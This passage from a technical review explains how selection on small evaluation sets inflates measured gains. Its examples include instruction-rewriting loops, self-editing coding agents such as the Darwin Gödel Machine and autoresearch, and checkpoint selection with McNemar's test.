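The lower figures do not necessarily mean that the gains were specific to one opponent. The Computer Chess Index uses balanced openings, which lead to more draws between strong engines. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the Elo scale in chess. The lists also use different hardware and time controls. Over a longer period, from version 10 to version 18, Stockfish gained between 272 and 424 Elo on the Computer Chess Index, depending on the time control.

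A gate could reduce the risk by having both versions play a varied group of outside engines, but measuring a gain with equal precision would take about four times as many games, assuming the noise per game is the same. In a direct match, every game compares the challenger with the incumbent. With outside opponents, each version plays only half the games, and the difference between their scores contains noise from both halves. Testing the November 2025 network this way would have taken more than 700,000 games instead of 182,000.

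## Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Developers can change a language model's behavior without retraining it if they rewrite its *instruction*, the text it reads before every task. An automated loop prompts a model for rewrites, scores them on questions with known answers, and keeps the best one if it scores higher than the current instruction. Most of these loops make every decision on the same small set of questions, whereas chess programmers can play another hundred thousand games when a result is unclear. Hu and Tang ran several hundred such loops and measured the true quality of the instructions on 600 questions that never influenced a decision.

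### The loop

Most of the loops used Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in versions with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The same model answered the questions and rewrote the instructions. The three tasks were sorting questions into 50 types by the kind of answer they need (TREC), assigning bank customers' messages to 77 categories (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each starting instruction was a single sentence, such as "Classify the question."

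In each round, the model receives a description of the task, the current instruction and four of its mistakes with the correct answers. It then writes four new instructions of up to about 120 words. The program scores these challengers on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items and promotes the best one if it scores higher than the incumbent. A run lasts 20 rounds and uses the same items throughout.

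With 16 items, one extra correct answer raises the score by 6.25 points. The 600 held-out items measure the difference between two instructions with a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points, so they give a rough estimate of how good a rewrite is but can't detect very small gains.

### How much of a measured lead is real

Hu and Tang assume that the true gains of rewrites follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The error that all the challengers in a round share, because they face the same incumbent, does not affect their ranking. The winner's true lead over the average challenger is therefore, on average, its measured lead times the *shrinkage factor*

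h = s²/(s² + e_η²),

where e_η is the standard deviation of a challenger's own error.

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model on TREC, s was 7.1 points. If a challenger's own error has a variance of 0.05 per item, e_η is 5.6 points on 16 items and h is 0.62, so a challenger that scores 10 points above the round's average is really about 6 points better. With 256 items, h rises to 0.96. For a newer model on Banking77, s was only 0.9 points, so h is 0.03 on 16 items and nearly all of the winner's measured lead is luck.

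A challenger can lead its round and still be worse than the incumbent, so the gate also needs an estimate of μ. Without a shared error, the threshold with the largest expected improvement in a single round is

τ = −μ·e²/s²,

where e² is the variance of the total error. Keep-if-better, the rule with a threshold of zero, is the best choice only if the average rewrite makes no difference. In pilot runs on TREC, rewrites after the first round had a μ of −9.4 points and an s of 7.1. If the total error has a variance of 0.1 per item, the best threshold is 11.7 points with 16 items and 0.7 points with 256. A one-sided test at the 5% level would require 13 and 3.3 points, because it takes no account of how good the proposals usually are. For the newer model on Banking77, μ was −1.0, and the best threshold with 16 items is 77 points. In practice, that gate should never promote anything.

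The full rule handles the shared error by looking at the other challengers in the round. If m is the average measured gain of the K challengers and e_c is the standard deviation of the shared error, a challenger's expected true gain is

μ + h·(measured gain − m) + [s²/(s² + e_η² + K·e_c²)]·(m − μ).

The gate promotes the challenger with the highest expected true gain if that gain is positive. In the TREC example, with 16 items and half of the error variance shared, suppose the best of four challengers has a measured gain of 12.5 points. If the others measure 0, −6.25 and −18.75, the best challenger's expected true gain is 1.8 points and the gate promotes it. If the others each measure 6.25, its expected true gain is −2.3 points and the gate rejects it. Rewrites are usually harmful here, so when all four appear to improve on the incumbent, the incumbent was probably unlucky on those items.

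If every rewrite is equally harmful, s is zero and no score justifies a promotion. With fresh items in each round, quality then drifts down under keep-if-better, even though every promoted rewrite scores higher than the incumbent. Real rewrites differ in quality, but keep-if-better still lowered held-out accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision when Hu and Tang replayed single decisions on 16 fresh items.

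### Most rewrites do harm

Hu and Tang scored every rewrite in some runs on the held-out items. On TREC, 75 to 100% of first-round rewrites beat the one-sentence instruction they started from. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Having a 14-billion-parameter model write instructions for the smallest model made little difference; 9 to 20% of later rewrites helped.

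Hu and Tang also used these runs to test the shrinkage factor. They repeatedly split the held-out items into two parts, picked each round's winner on one part and measured its lead again on the other. When they used 16 items to pick the winner, between 1% and 51% of its measured lead was real. Across nine combinations of model, task and software, the predicted share differed from the observed share by an average of 0.06, or 0.03 when they replaced the normal distribution with the actual spread of gains.

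The model also predicted first-round promotions well on average in ordinary loops. With 16 items, the measured gain from these promotions exceeded the true gain by 9.1 points, compared with a prediction of 9.0. The predictions were less accurate for individual tasks. On Banking77 the difference was 12.9 points instead of the predicted 7.0, though this is based on only four promotions.

### The preregistered tests

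Hu and Tang then wrote down five hypotheses, fixed the gate settings and started 336 new runs with new held-out items. In the earlier runs, the model had seen its mistakes on the selection set, so a larger set also gave it more to learn from. In the new runs, the mistakes came from a separate pool, and the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. Each table entry is the average of eight runs under keep-if-better.

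| Model and task | True gain, 16 items | True gain, 256 items | Inflation of final score, 16 items | Inflation of final score, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 points | 24.2 points | 17.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 points | 20.4 points | 16.6 points | 1.3 points |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 points | −0.5 points | 13.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 points | 3.1 points | 19.6 points | 4.9 points |

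The hypothesis about inflation had the strongest support. Final scores on the selection set exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 items and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058).

Larger selection sets clearly raised true gains on TREC but not on GSM8K, where the difference was 1.6 points with a standard error of 2.2. GSM8K offered little improvement to select for, since no gate gained more than 3.1 points with either amount of data.

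A decline in the exploratory runs also failed to replicate. In three early Banking77 runs with 16 items, accuracy fell by an average of 5.4 points, though the loss was not significant. In the new runs, accuracy fell by an average of only 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7, while scores on the selection set rose by 12.5 points. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) found a larger loss, 4.9 points, for the most fragile model in similar experiments with no real improvement available.

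Two gates that were more careful than keep-if-better did not beat it over whole runs. A Bayesian gate used the full rule above, with μ and s estimated from pilot runs. With 16 items, it ended 2.1 points below keep-if-better (95% interval for the difference, −4.3 to 0.1). The other gate, *select-then-confirm*, chose the best rewrite on half of the items and promoted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half. With only eight items in each half, it ended 1.6 points below keep-if-better, a difference that could easily be chance.

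An ordinary significance test at the 5% level was much worse on TREC. It made three promotions in 16 runs, compared with 41 under keep-if-better, and its accuracy was 7.4 points lower with the smaller model and 12.3 points lower with the larger one. A gate that rarely promotes a rewrite is safe when nearly all rewrites are harmful, but on TREC the significance test missed the large gains available early in a run.

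The Bayesian gate had looked better in the replay of single decisions, where it beat keep-if-better by 0.77 points per decision with 16 items. Most of this advantage came from promoting rewrites in 8% of decisions instead of 44%, and over half of those it promoted were still harmful. The replay also drew new items for every decision, whereas a complete run reuses them. Reuse may already make keep-if-better promote fewer rewrites, which would leave fewer harmful promotions for a stricter gate to prevent.

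The whole-run test was not entirely fair to the Bayesian gate either. Hu and Tang later found that their pilot calculation had subtracted too much noise, which made s too small and the gate too strict. On GSM8K, where the gate ended 5.7 points below keep-if-better, its settings came from a single pilot run. Better estimates might improve the gate, but a team would need a large evaluation set to get them and could use that set for selection instead.

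### Blocking by a lucky incumbent

When items are reused, an incumbent's luck on them can lower the measured gains of later challengers. In the preregistered runs, this luck built up over time. With 16 items, the incumbent's score was inflated by an average of 7.6 points more than the starting instruction's in the first three rounds, and 13.6 points more in rounds 11 to 20. With 256 items, this difference grew from zero to only 1.7 points.

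The promotions are also consistent with blocking. When a rewrite replaced an incumbent that the loop had already selected on the same 16 items, its measured gain was too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points that Hu and Tang's model predicts for fresh items. A lucky incumbent would produce this difference.

It is less clear how many good rewrites the gate blocks. In the runs with held-out scores for every rewrite, the share that beat the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share with a positive held-out gain fell only from 50% to 16%, so the gate seems to have rejected many improvements. But nearly all of these late gains were smaller than 1.8 points, about one standard error of the held-out measurement, so many may not be real. The share with larger gains fell from 32% to 2.3%, about as fast as the share that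 beat the incumbent on the selection set. These runs also used 256 selection items, so they provide little evidence about sets of 16, where luck inflates the incumbent's score much more.

Drawing new items for each round removes the blocking. Hu and Tang tried this on TREC with 64 items, using three runs with fresh items and three with reused ones. The loops with fresh items made 33 promotions, of which 39% were harmful, while the loops with reused items made 16, of which 25% were harmful. The final gain was 14.4 points with fresh items and 21.3 with reused items. A possible reason, suggested by Antipov and Doerr's proof for evolutionary algorithms, is that a stored lucky score can keep a search from accepting worse challengers. However, three runs are too few to settle the question, and the loops with fresh items also produced fewer valid rewrites per round.

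### Better starting points and prompt optimizers

Much of the improvement on TREC came from replacing a very poor starting instruction. With Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model, the first round produced 90 to 112% of the final gain on TREC and Banking77. Hu and Tang therefore restarted the loop from a competent instruction from an earlier run.

They also tested GEPA and MIPROv2, two *prompt optimizers*, which are programs that improve instructions automatically. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) describes how GEPA works. GEPA keeps a pool of instructions. In each step, it picks an instruction that does best on at least some of the selection items, and a language model reads examples of work done with it and rewrites it. If the rewrite does better on a small batch of training questions, GEPA scores it on the whole selection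 set and adds it to the pool. At the end, GEPA returns the instruction with the highest score. MIPROv2 writes a list of instructions first, then searches among them. In the table, the reported gain is the improvement on the selection set, and the true gain is the improvement on the 600 held-out items.

| Method and starting point | Task | 16 items, reported / true gain | 256 items, reported / true gain |
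|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better, competent start | TREC | 14.8 / −1.5 points | 6.0 / 4.6 points |
| Keep-if-better, competent start | Banking77 | 11.7 / 0.2 points | 3.6 / 2.0 points |
| GEPA, one-sentence start | TREC | 45.0 / 18.5 points | 17.0 / 19.0 points |
| GEPA, one-sentence start | Banking77 | 22.5 / 3.7 points | 4.5 / 0.8 points |
| GEPA, competent start | TREC | 25.0 / 1.6 points | 3.0 / 0.8 points |
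| GEPA, competent start | Banking77 | 25.0 / 4.1 points | 3.7 / 1.9 points |
| MIPROv2, one-sentence start | TREC | 11.2 / 5.8 points | 12.1 / 11.4 points |
| MIPROv2, one-sentence start | Banking77 | 5.0 / −1.6 points | 2.5 / 0.1 points |

With a selection set of 16 items, GEPA's reported gains were 19 to 27 points too high. A larger set corrected the reported gains but did not produce better instructions. GEPA had the same number of evaluations in both cases, and scoring one instruction on 256 items takes as many evaluations as scoring sixteen on 16 items. When GEPA started from one sentence, its pool held 91 instructions with the small set and only 9 with the large one. The wider search with the small set seems to have made up for the worse final choice.

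MIPROv2 chose from almost the same list of instructions with both selection sets, and the larger set roughly doubled its true gain on TREC. The larger set also used sixteen times as many evaluations, so whether a larger set is worth using depends partly on what else the team could do with the same budget.

These results concern the scores that the optimizers use to select instructions. GEPA's developers measured their published gains on separate test sets, so those gains do not have this bias.

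Mitra and Mahmud (2026) found a similar gap in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, where they used GPT-5 to rewrite instructions for two smaller models. Over 17 runs, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the selection items and 5.2 on new ones. In one run, on a legal task with 25 selection items, accuracy rose 12 points on those items but fell 2 points on the test items. The rewrite changed whether the model answered correctly on 35% of the test items. At that rate, a gain measured on 25 items has a standard error of about 12 points.

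Giummarra and colleagues show how to check whether a reported gain is larger than luck would produce. They took the difference in score between the selected and starting instructions on each selection item and shifted these differences to average zero. They then simulated as many attempts as the optimizer had made, flipping the signs of the differences at random, and kept the best result. With DeepSeek V4 Flash on mathematics problems, the reported gain was 6.0 points for both GEPA and another optimizer, SkillOpt. GEPA had compared three instructions on 100 problems, and luck alone produced a gain of 4.9 points or more in only 5% of simulations. SkillOpt had made 20 attempts on 50 problems, and the best gain from luck was typically 6.2 points. On new problems, accuracy rose by 5.6 points with GEPA and 0.4 with SkillOpt. The check is only a rough guide because it treats the attempts as independent,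 and rewrites of the same text are not.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tested eleven models on mathematics and law questions. Reporting the highest score gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value on average, depending on the subject and optimizer. Only part of this gap is luck, because the reference is an almost equally weighted average over all the instructions that an optimizer kept, which makes it lower than the true accuracy of a good choice. When they picked the best instruction on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, it still beat the reference by 0.1 to 2.3 points. By that comparison, luck accounts for roughly 0.7 to 0.9 points of the gap.

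Some teams optimise accuracy for the worst-performing group of users or questions. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) notes that the reported gain can also be too low in this case. If a rewrite raises that group's accuracy above another group's, the other group becomes the worst, and the score reflects only part of the first group's improvement.

### An audit on 64 unused items

A team can estimate a loop's real progress by scoring the starting instruction and the current one on items that never influence selection. Hu and Tang simulated such audits with data from their runs. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of the gain reported after 19 rounds.

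| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Error, 16 selection items | Error, 256 selection items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the selection set | 0 | 15.5 points | 4.7 points |
| Each promotion's lead shrunk by h | 0 | 10.7 points | 5.3 points |
| Audit on 16 unused items | 32 | 10.7 points | 12.3 points |
| Audit on 64 unused items | 128 | 5.7 points | 6.7 points |
| Audit on 128 unused items | 256 | 4.4 points | 5.1 points |

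For loops with 16 selection items, an audit on 64 items cut the error from 15.5 to 5.7 points and removed the average bias of 10.8 points. The audit took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number the loop used to score its challengers. Shrinking the gains needs no extra evaluations and also removed most of the average bias, but it overcorrected on TREC and undercorrected on the other two tasks. Shrinking also cannot detect luck that has built up in the incumbent, because that luck affects all the challengers in a round equally.

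An error of 5.7 points is still about as large as the average true gain in these runs, 6.2 points. Reducing the error to 2 points would take about 500 audit items. With 256 selection items, the loop's own score had little bias and was more accurate than the 64-item audit. The audit stays unbiased only if nobody uses it to choose between instructions.

### Limits of the study

Hu and Tang tested only instructions, on three tasks that a program can grade, with models of at most 27 billion parameters. They did not test agents or programming tasks. Agents' results vary more from one attempt to the next, and Hu and Tang's model predicts a larger winner's curse if that variation differs between challengers. Some of their evidence is weaker than the preregistered tests. They compared predicted and observed overstatement in ordinary loops only after seeing the runs, and they added the second half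 of the keep-if-better runs from a competent start after seeing the first half.

Twelve TREC questions in the held-out set also appeared in the pool from which the loops drew their items, but removing them did not change the main conclusions. On GSM8K, the same starting instruction got different marks on up to 9.8% of the items from one run to another, although the model was set to always choose its most likely next word. Processing many requests together can cause tiny rounding differences, which can change a long answer.

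### A frozen model as a control

Random changes of this kind can look like learning. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied a related form of self-improvement, in which a model changes its weights by training on its own answers instead of rewriting its instruction. They ran the same evaluations on an untrained copy of the model, Qwen3-8B. The untrained copy answered 200 mathematics problems once each in two evaluations, and appeared to learn six problems and forget nine between them. Sending the requests one at a time cut the number of changed results from 16 to 4.

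Taking more samples per problem did not eliminate false gains. Researchers sometimes count a problem as newly solvable if the original model never solved it in many attempts and the trained model solves it at least once. With 128 attempts per problem, the untrained copy appeared to gain 7 of 25 competition problems under this rule. Requiring two correct answers reduced the count to zero in that comparison, but the stricter rule still produced an average false-gain rate of 5.8% over 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself. Only a test against eleven pooled evaluations of the untrained model produced no false gains.

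With these controls in place, Xu and colleagues still found real losses. One method trained the model on its own solutions that reached the correct answer. Average accuracy on 1,163 problems rose by 5.6 points, but the model failed 106 problems that it had solved before, compared with about 8 for the untrained copy. Xu and colleagues had chosen problems near the limit of the model's ability, so losses on an ordinary set would probably be rarer. A gate based only on average accuracy would still promote this model. The same can happen when a model edits instructions. Hamm and Zhang (2026) found in *TAME* that 13 of 30 loops lost a whole category of tasks at some point while the average score rose.

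## Agents that edit code and keep what scores better

An AI agent includes both instructions and the code around its model. This code, called a *scaffold* or *harness*, controls which tools the model can use, what it remembers and how often it retries. Language models can now rewrite their own scaffolds, and developers use benchmark scores to choose among the versions.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

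Jürgen Schmidhuber described a *Gödel machine*, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible for real software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (DGM; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The DGM keeps an archive of coding agents that all use the same frozen language model. It scores them on SWE-bench, a set of tasks in which an agent must change an existing code repository so that hidden tests pass.

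The archive starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each of 80 iterations, the DGM picks a parent from the archive with a probability proportional to

σ(10·(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c),

where s is the share of tasks the agent solves, c is the number of children it already has, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). An agent that solves 50% of its tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves 20% and has as many children. The DGM then often draws one of the parent's failed tasks at random. A separate reasoning model reads the log of that failure and proposes a general improvement, which the parent builds into its own code.

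The new agent first attempts 10 tasks. If it still works, it attempts 50 more, and if it solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140. The archive admits any agent that runs and can still edit code, even one that scores below its parent. The DGM therefore has no keep-if-better threshold. It selects by favouring high-scoring agents as parents and by reporting the best agent at the end.

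The best agent solved 50% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the original. In a second experiment, on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, a gain of 24 points. On the full benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points. The full benchmark includes the search tasks, so the gain on unseen tasks alone was probably even smaller.

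Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions. The best SWE-bench score was 39% when the original agent made every edit, and 23% when there was no archive and the system always edited the latest working agent. They concluded that both self-editing and the archive were essential.

### What a single edit does

In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) used the DGM's public logs to examine the edits one at a time. A typical edit in the main SWE-bench run repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. The average change in score was +1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2.

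Because the DGM draws the failed task at random, the parent's other failures serve as a control group. If an edit responds to the failure that prompted it, it should repair that task more often than the others. Across 145 edits in six runs, 12 (8.3%) repaired the task that prompted them, while chance alone would give 16.4. The edits repaired 11.6% of the parents' other failures, and the difference is well within chance. The test would have had an 89% chance of detecting an advantage of 8 percentage points.

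The edits may still have been useful. An edit that helps equally with every failure shows no such advantage, and the DGM prompts for general improvements. Three different failures led to the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. The agent that writes the code is also given only the proposal, not the failure.

More direct feedback can produce more targeted edits without improving the agent. In a separate experiment, Rong He showed a small model a question it had failed and the correct answer, and asked it to revise its own instructions. The revisions fixed 52% of the questions shown and 27% of the other failures, but overall accuracy fell by an average of 19 points. Many revisions rewrote a line that had kept answers short and in the right format.

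### Selection over undirected edits

If the average edit barely helps, the rise from 20% to 50% needs another explanation. To test whether selection alone could produce it, Rong He had to estimate how much the edits' real effects vary. In the run without an archive, score changes had a standard deviation of 3.3 points. The noise from retesting an agent would be no larger than that, even if none of those edits had any effect. Assuming similar noise in the main run, the real effects there had a standard deviation of √(7.2² − 3.3²), or about 6.4 points.

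The simulation gave each edit a random true effect, with an average of zero and this spread, and made the effects smaller as an agent had less room to improve. It used each run's own share of edits that produced a working agent, added testing noise, and followed the DGM's rules for choosing parents and admitting agents. Rong He simulated each run 2,000 times.

| SWE-bench run | Assumed real spread of edits | Best score observed | Best score simulated, median | Middle 90% of simulations |
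|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 6.4 points | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.37–0.65 |
| Original agent makes every edit | 6.1 points | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.31–0.59 |
| No archive | 0 points | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.23–0.27 |

Even when edits don't help on average, keeping the one that scores best can produce a large gain, as in breeding and evolution. If the real effects of ten edits to one parent have a spread of 6.4 points and the test adds noise of 2.3, the edit with the highest score is on average about 9 points better than the parent.

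The simulation shows that selection alone could have produced the rise, but not that it did. Its settings came from the same runs it reproduces, and the range of simulated scores is wide. The average edit effect of +1.1 points has a standard error of about 1.2, so the edits may have helped by 2 or 3 points on average. The run without an archive is also a weak comparison, because its simulation assumes both no selection and no real differences between edits. If the effects of its roughly 25 working edits had varied by 6.4 points each, their combined effect would typically have been around 30 points up or down, but the score hardly moved. Edits in that run therefore seem to have had smaller effects for some reason other than the lack of selection.

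A rising score is therefore poor evidence that the agent is getting better at improving itself. In the logs, better parents did not produce larger gains, and the average gain fell by 2.1 points for every ten generations. But when agents edited themselves, 49% of attempts on SWE-bench produced a working agent, compared with 33% when the original agent made the edits. This left more candidates to select from, though the benefit is limited because the share of working agents cannot exceed 100%. Rong He recommends reporting the quality of candidates before screening as well as after, which would show whether the improvement comes from the proposer or the gate.

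### Gains on new tasks

The spread of 6.4 points describes how edits differ on the particular tasks in the test. An edit that repairs seven of those tasks and breaks six may do neither on new ones. With 13 discordant tasks out of 58, the formula √(d/n) gives a standard error of 6.2 points for the gain on the whole population of tasks. That leaves a spread of about 3.6 points in the edits' true gains. Hu and Tang's shrinkage factor implies that an edit scoring 10 points above the average would keep about 8 points of that lead if tested again on the same tasks, but only 2.5 on new ones. These figures are rough because they come from 39 edits.

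Zhang and colleagues provide a better check by testing each run's best agent on the other benchmark. The agent selected on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, about twice the original agent's 14.2% and close to the 30.7% solved by the agent selected on Polyglot itself, so most of the improvement was general. The agent selected on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original. That gain is 1.4 standard errors if, on 22% of 200 tasks, one of the two agents succeeds and the other fails.

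After Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the language model inside the agents, the original scaffold solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the selected one solved 59.5%. The improvement did not depend on the model used in the search, though this test used the same benchmark that had guided selection.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *autoresearch*, which applies a stricter gate to code that trains a language model. A coding agent edits the training program, trains a small model for up to five minutes and checks the model's *validation loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts text outside its training data. If the loss falls, the agent keeps the edit and uses the new code as the baseline for the next attempt, as *Karpathy Agent Portends AI Final Boss Battle* describes. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran 700 experiments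 in two days and found 20 improvements.

Luck alone would produce some of these kept edits. Suppose no edit has any real effect and the agent compares each new run with the best score so far. The first edit then has a one in two chance of setting a record, the second one in three, and so on, which adds up to about six kept edits in 700. If the agent retrained the baseline for every comparison, about 350 would pass. Comparing against a stored lucky score therefore rejects most worthless edits, but it risks lock-in. In practice many edits make the loss worse, so fewer than six would pass by luck.

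*Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) reports 26 five-minute runs of a version of autoresearch for Apple computers. When only the random starting weights changed, the same code gave losses with a standard deviation of 0.038 bits per byte. Two of the three edits tested had effects about three and nine times that standard deviation, so one run of each version would usually be enough to detect them. Detecting a gain of 0.01 bits per byte with 80% power would take about 230 runs of each version, or 38 hours of training in total.

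Karpathy used a much faster Nvidia H100 processor, where the noise may be far smaller. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, describes a 10.5-hour session in which the agent lowered the loss by 2.82%, or about 0.03 bits per byte. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, by anwarshamim01, counts 126 experiments in that overnight session.

At least one kept edit almost certainly scored better by luck. A participant in a Hacker News thread posted by simonpure noticed that the last improvement in Karpathy's published plot came from changing the random seed from 42 to 137. A seed only sets which random numbers the program draws, so no seed is better than another in general. According to adlrocha, some gains from one session did not appear in the next.

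Researchers who compare AI systems on similar training tasks face the same noise. Prime Intellect ran most of its tests at least three times and continued the most promising attempt. Repeating a test reduces the effect of one unlucky run, but picking the best attempt reintroduces the winner's curse, because the attempt that looks best is likely to have benefited from luck.

### Transfer to a larger model

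Karpathy's agent had searched with a 12-layer model, and he then applied the 20 edits together to a 24-layer model. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, an 11% reduction. It also reports that the gains from the edits were additive.

This is a useful outside check because neither the larger model nor the time to match GPT-2 had influenced which edits the agent kept. Edits kept because of a lucky seed or an accidental fit to the validation text would be unlikely to speed up a different model. The result is evidence that the 20 edits help as a group, but a few could account for the gain while several did nothing. Testing the larger model with each edit removed in turn would show which ones matter, but would take at least 20 more training runs.

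The check also has some noise. According to Mintlify's copy of the rules for Karpathy's public leaderboard, a model must exceed GPT-2's score on a benchmark called CORE, and this score can be noisy. A lucky run can therefore pass with slightly less training than it should need. An entry must also beat the current record, so the leaderboard is an update gate too, and its records will be somewhat too fast if people submit only their best attempts.

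Kahn reports that Karpathy expects AI companies to test ideas on small models and promote the best to "increasingly larger scales". Results from each larger model provide new evidence as long as the agent does not use them to choose its next edits. If it does, they become part of the selection set and the team needs another check.

### Evolved scaffolds at equal compute

An improvement can also be real but no greater than a cheaper method would have achieved. Critics told Karpathy that companies had automated such searches for years, and he replied that the older methods were much weaker. The DGM raises a similar issue because some of its agents learned to attempt a task several times and choose the best solution, which uses more computation. The original agent might also have solved more tasks with several attempts.

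*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods by giving each the same number of attempts, five per task. It tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark for agents that work through the command line. *Harness evolution* used its attempts to revise one scaffold for all tasks. *Parallel sampling* kept the original scaffold and chose among five independent solutions, while *sequential refinement* kept it and let the model revise its previous solution. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved.

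| Method | All tasks, no access to the tests | All tasks, with access to the tests | 34 tasks not used in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | 63.2 |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | — |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | — |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 63.2 |

The middle column favours parallel sampling because it counts a task as solved if any of five solutions passes the tests, whereas the figure for harness evolution comes from a single attempt with the selected scaffold. Counted the same way, harness evolution solves 79.0% of the tasks, still slightly fewer than parallel sampling. Most of harness evolution's apparent benefit came from having several tries. On the 34 unused tasks, the evolved scaffold made no difference on average. An improvement there could have justified evolving it, since it needs only one attempt at each new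 task.

That last result is less conclusive than it looks. The search chose its scaffold on ten validation tasks, each worth 10 points, so it could easily have missed a better one. With 34 test tasks, the average over three models and two runs probably has a standard error of at least 3 points. The models also scored 63% at the start, whereas the DGM's original agent solved only 20% of its SWE-bench tasks and had more to gain from better tools.

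Wang and colleagues found clear gains on tasks with more room for improvement. On 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent must discover the rules by playing, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it refined its play with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 when it could also rewrite the scaffold. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The budget was 2,000 actions in every case, so extra actions do not explain the difference. But the agents adapted a scaffold to each game separately, so a developer would still have to test a scaffold on other games before promoting it.

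## Fine-tuned checkpoints audited on the data that chose their parent

Developers who fine-tune a language model usually save several *checkpoints*, which are copies of its weights from different training runs or different points in one run. They keep the checkpoint that scores best on a selection set. If they later train it further, this checkpoint, the *parent*, is the incumbent, and the resulting *child* is the challenger. The parent's answers on the selection set are already saved, so testing the child on the same items takes half as many model calls as testing both models on new items. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, prove that under certain conditions a developer can reuse those answers and still limit the risk of a false promotion.

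### The cost of discarding the selection set

In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) used 75 training runs to measure how much luck inflates the score of a checkpoint picked this way. They picked each run's most accurate checkpoint on half of the test items and compared it with the run's final checkpoint on both halves. The picked checkpoint led by an average of 1.33 points on the half used to pick it and 0.05 points on the other half, so nearly all of its lead on the first half was luck.

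Standard tests assume that nobody used the test items to choose either model, so the usual advice is to discard the selection set and compare parent and child on fresh items. A fresh item takes two calls, one to each model, while a reused item takes only the call to the child. With 256 calls, a developer gets either 128 fresh pairs or 256 reused ones. With 334 calls, the developer gets either 167 fresh pairs or 256 reused pairs plus 39 fresh ones.

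If the models disagree on 22% of items, roughly the rate in much of Chen and Li's data, the measured gain has a standard error of 4.1 points with 128 pairs and 2.9 points with 256. A child then needs a true gain of about 10 points to have an 80% chance of passing a one-sided 5% test on 128 pairs. With 256 pairs, it needs about 7 points if selection has no effect.

### The parent's luck lowers the measured gain

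As in Hu and Tang's loops, an incumbent that scored well partly by luck is harder to beat when the challenger is tested on the same items. Reusing the data that selected the parent understates the child's gain by the parent's score inflation minus the child's. This bias can block good challengers, but it also makes worthless ones less likely to pass.

In Chen and Li's main experiments, the parent's inflation averaged 2.2 points on one task and 1.7 on the other, while the child's was about 0.5 on both. Reusing the data that chose the parent therefore understated the child's gain by an average of 1.7 and 1.2 points. In a separate experiment, they tested updates on 32 items and varied how many of those items had also been used to pick the best of four parents. The benefit from the tested updates fell almost in proportion as the overlap grew.

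A downward bias on average does not by itself guarantee a low rate of false promotions. Depending on the test, a child that is no better than its parent might still pass too often by luck.

### McNemar's exact test

In 1947 the psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test for paired results that uses only the items on which the two results differ. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact one-sided version to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. Chen and Li use the same test to look for an improvement. If the child alone is right on b items and the parent alone on c, the p-value is the chance of at least b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The child passes if the p-value is 5% or less.

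Suppose the models disagree on nine items. If the child wins eight of them, the p-value is (9 + 1)/512, or 2.0%, and it passes. If it wins seven, the p-value is (36 + 9 + 1)/512, or 9.0%, and it fails. With 256 items in total, a common test based on the normal distribution would pass a child with seven wins. It would also pass a child with three wins and no losses, but when the models disagree on three items, a child that is only as good as its parent gets that result one time in eight.

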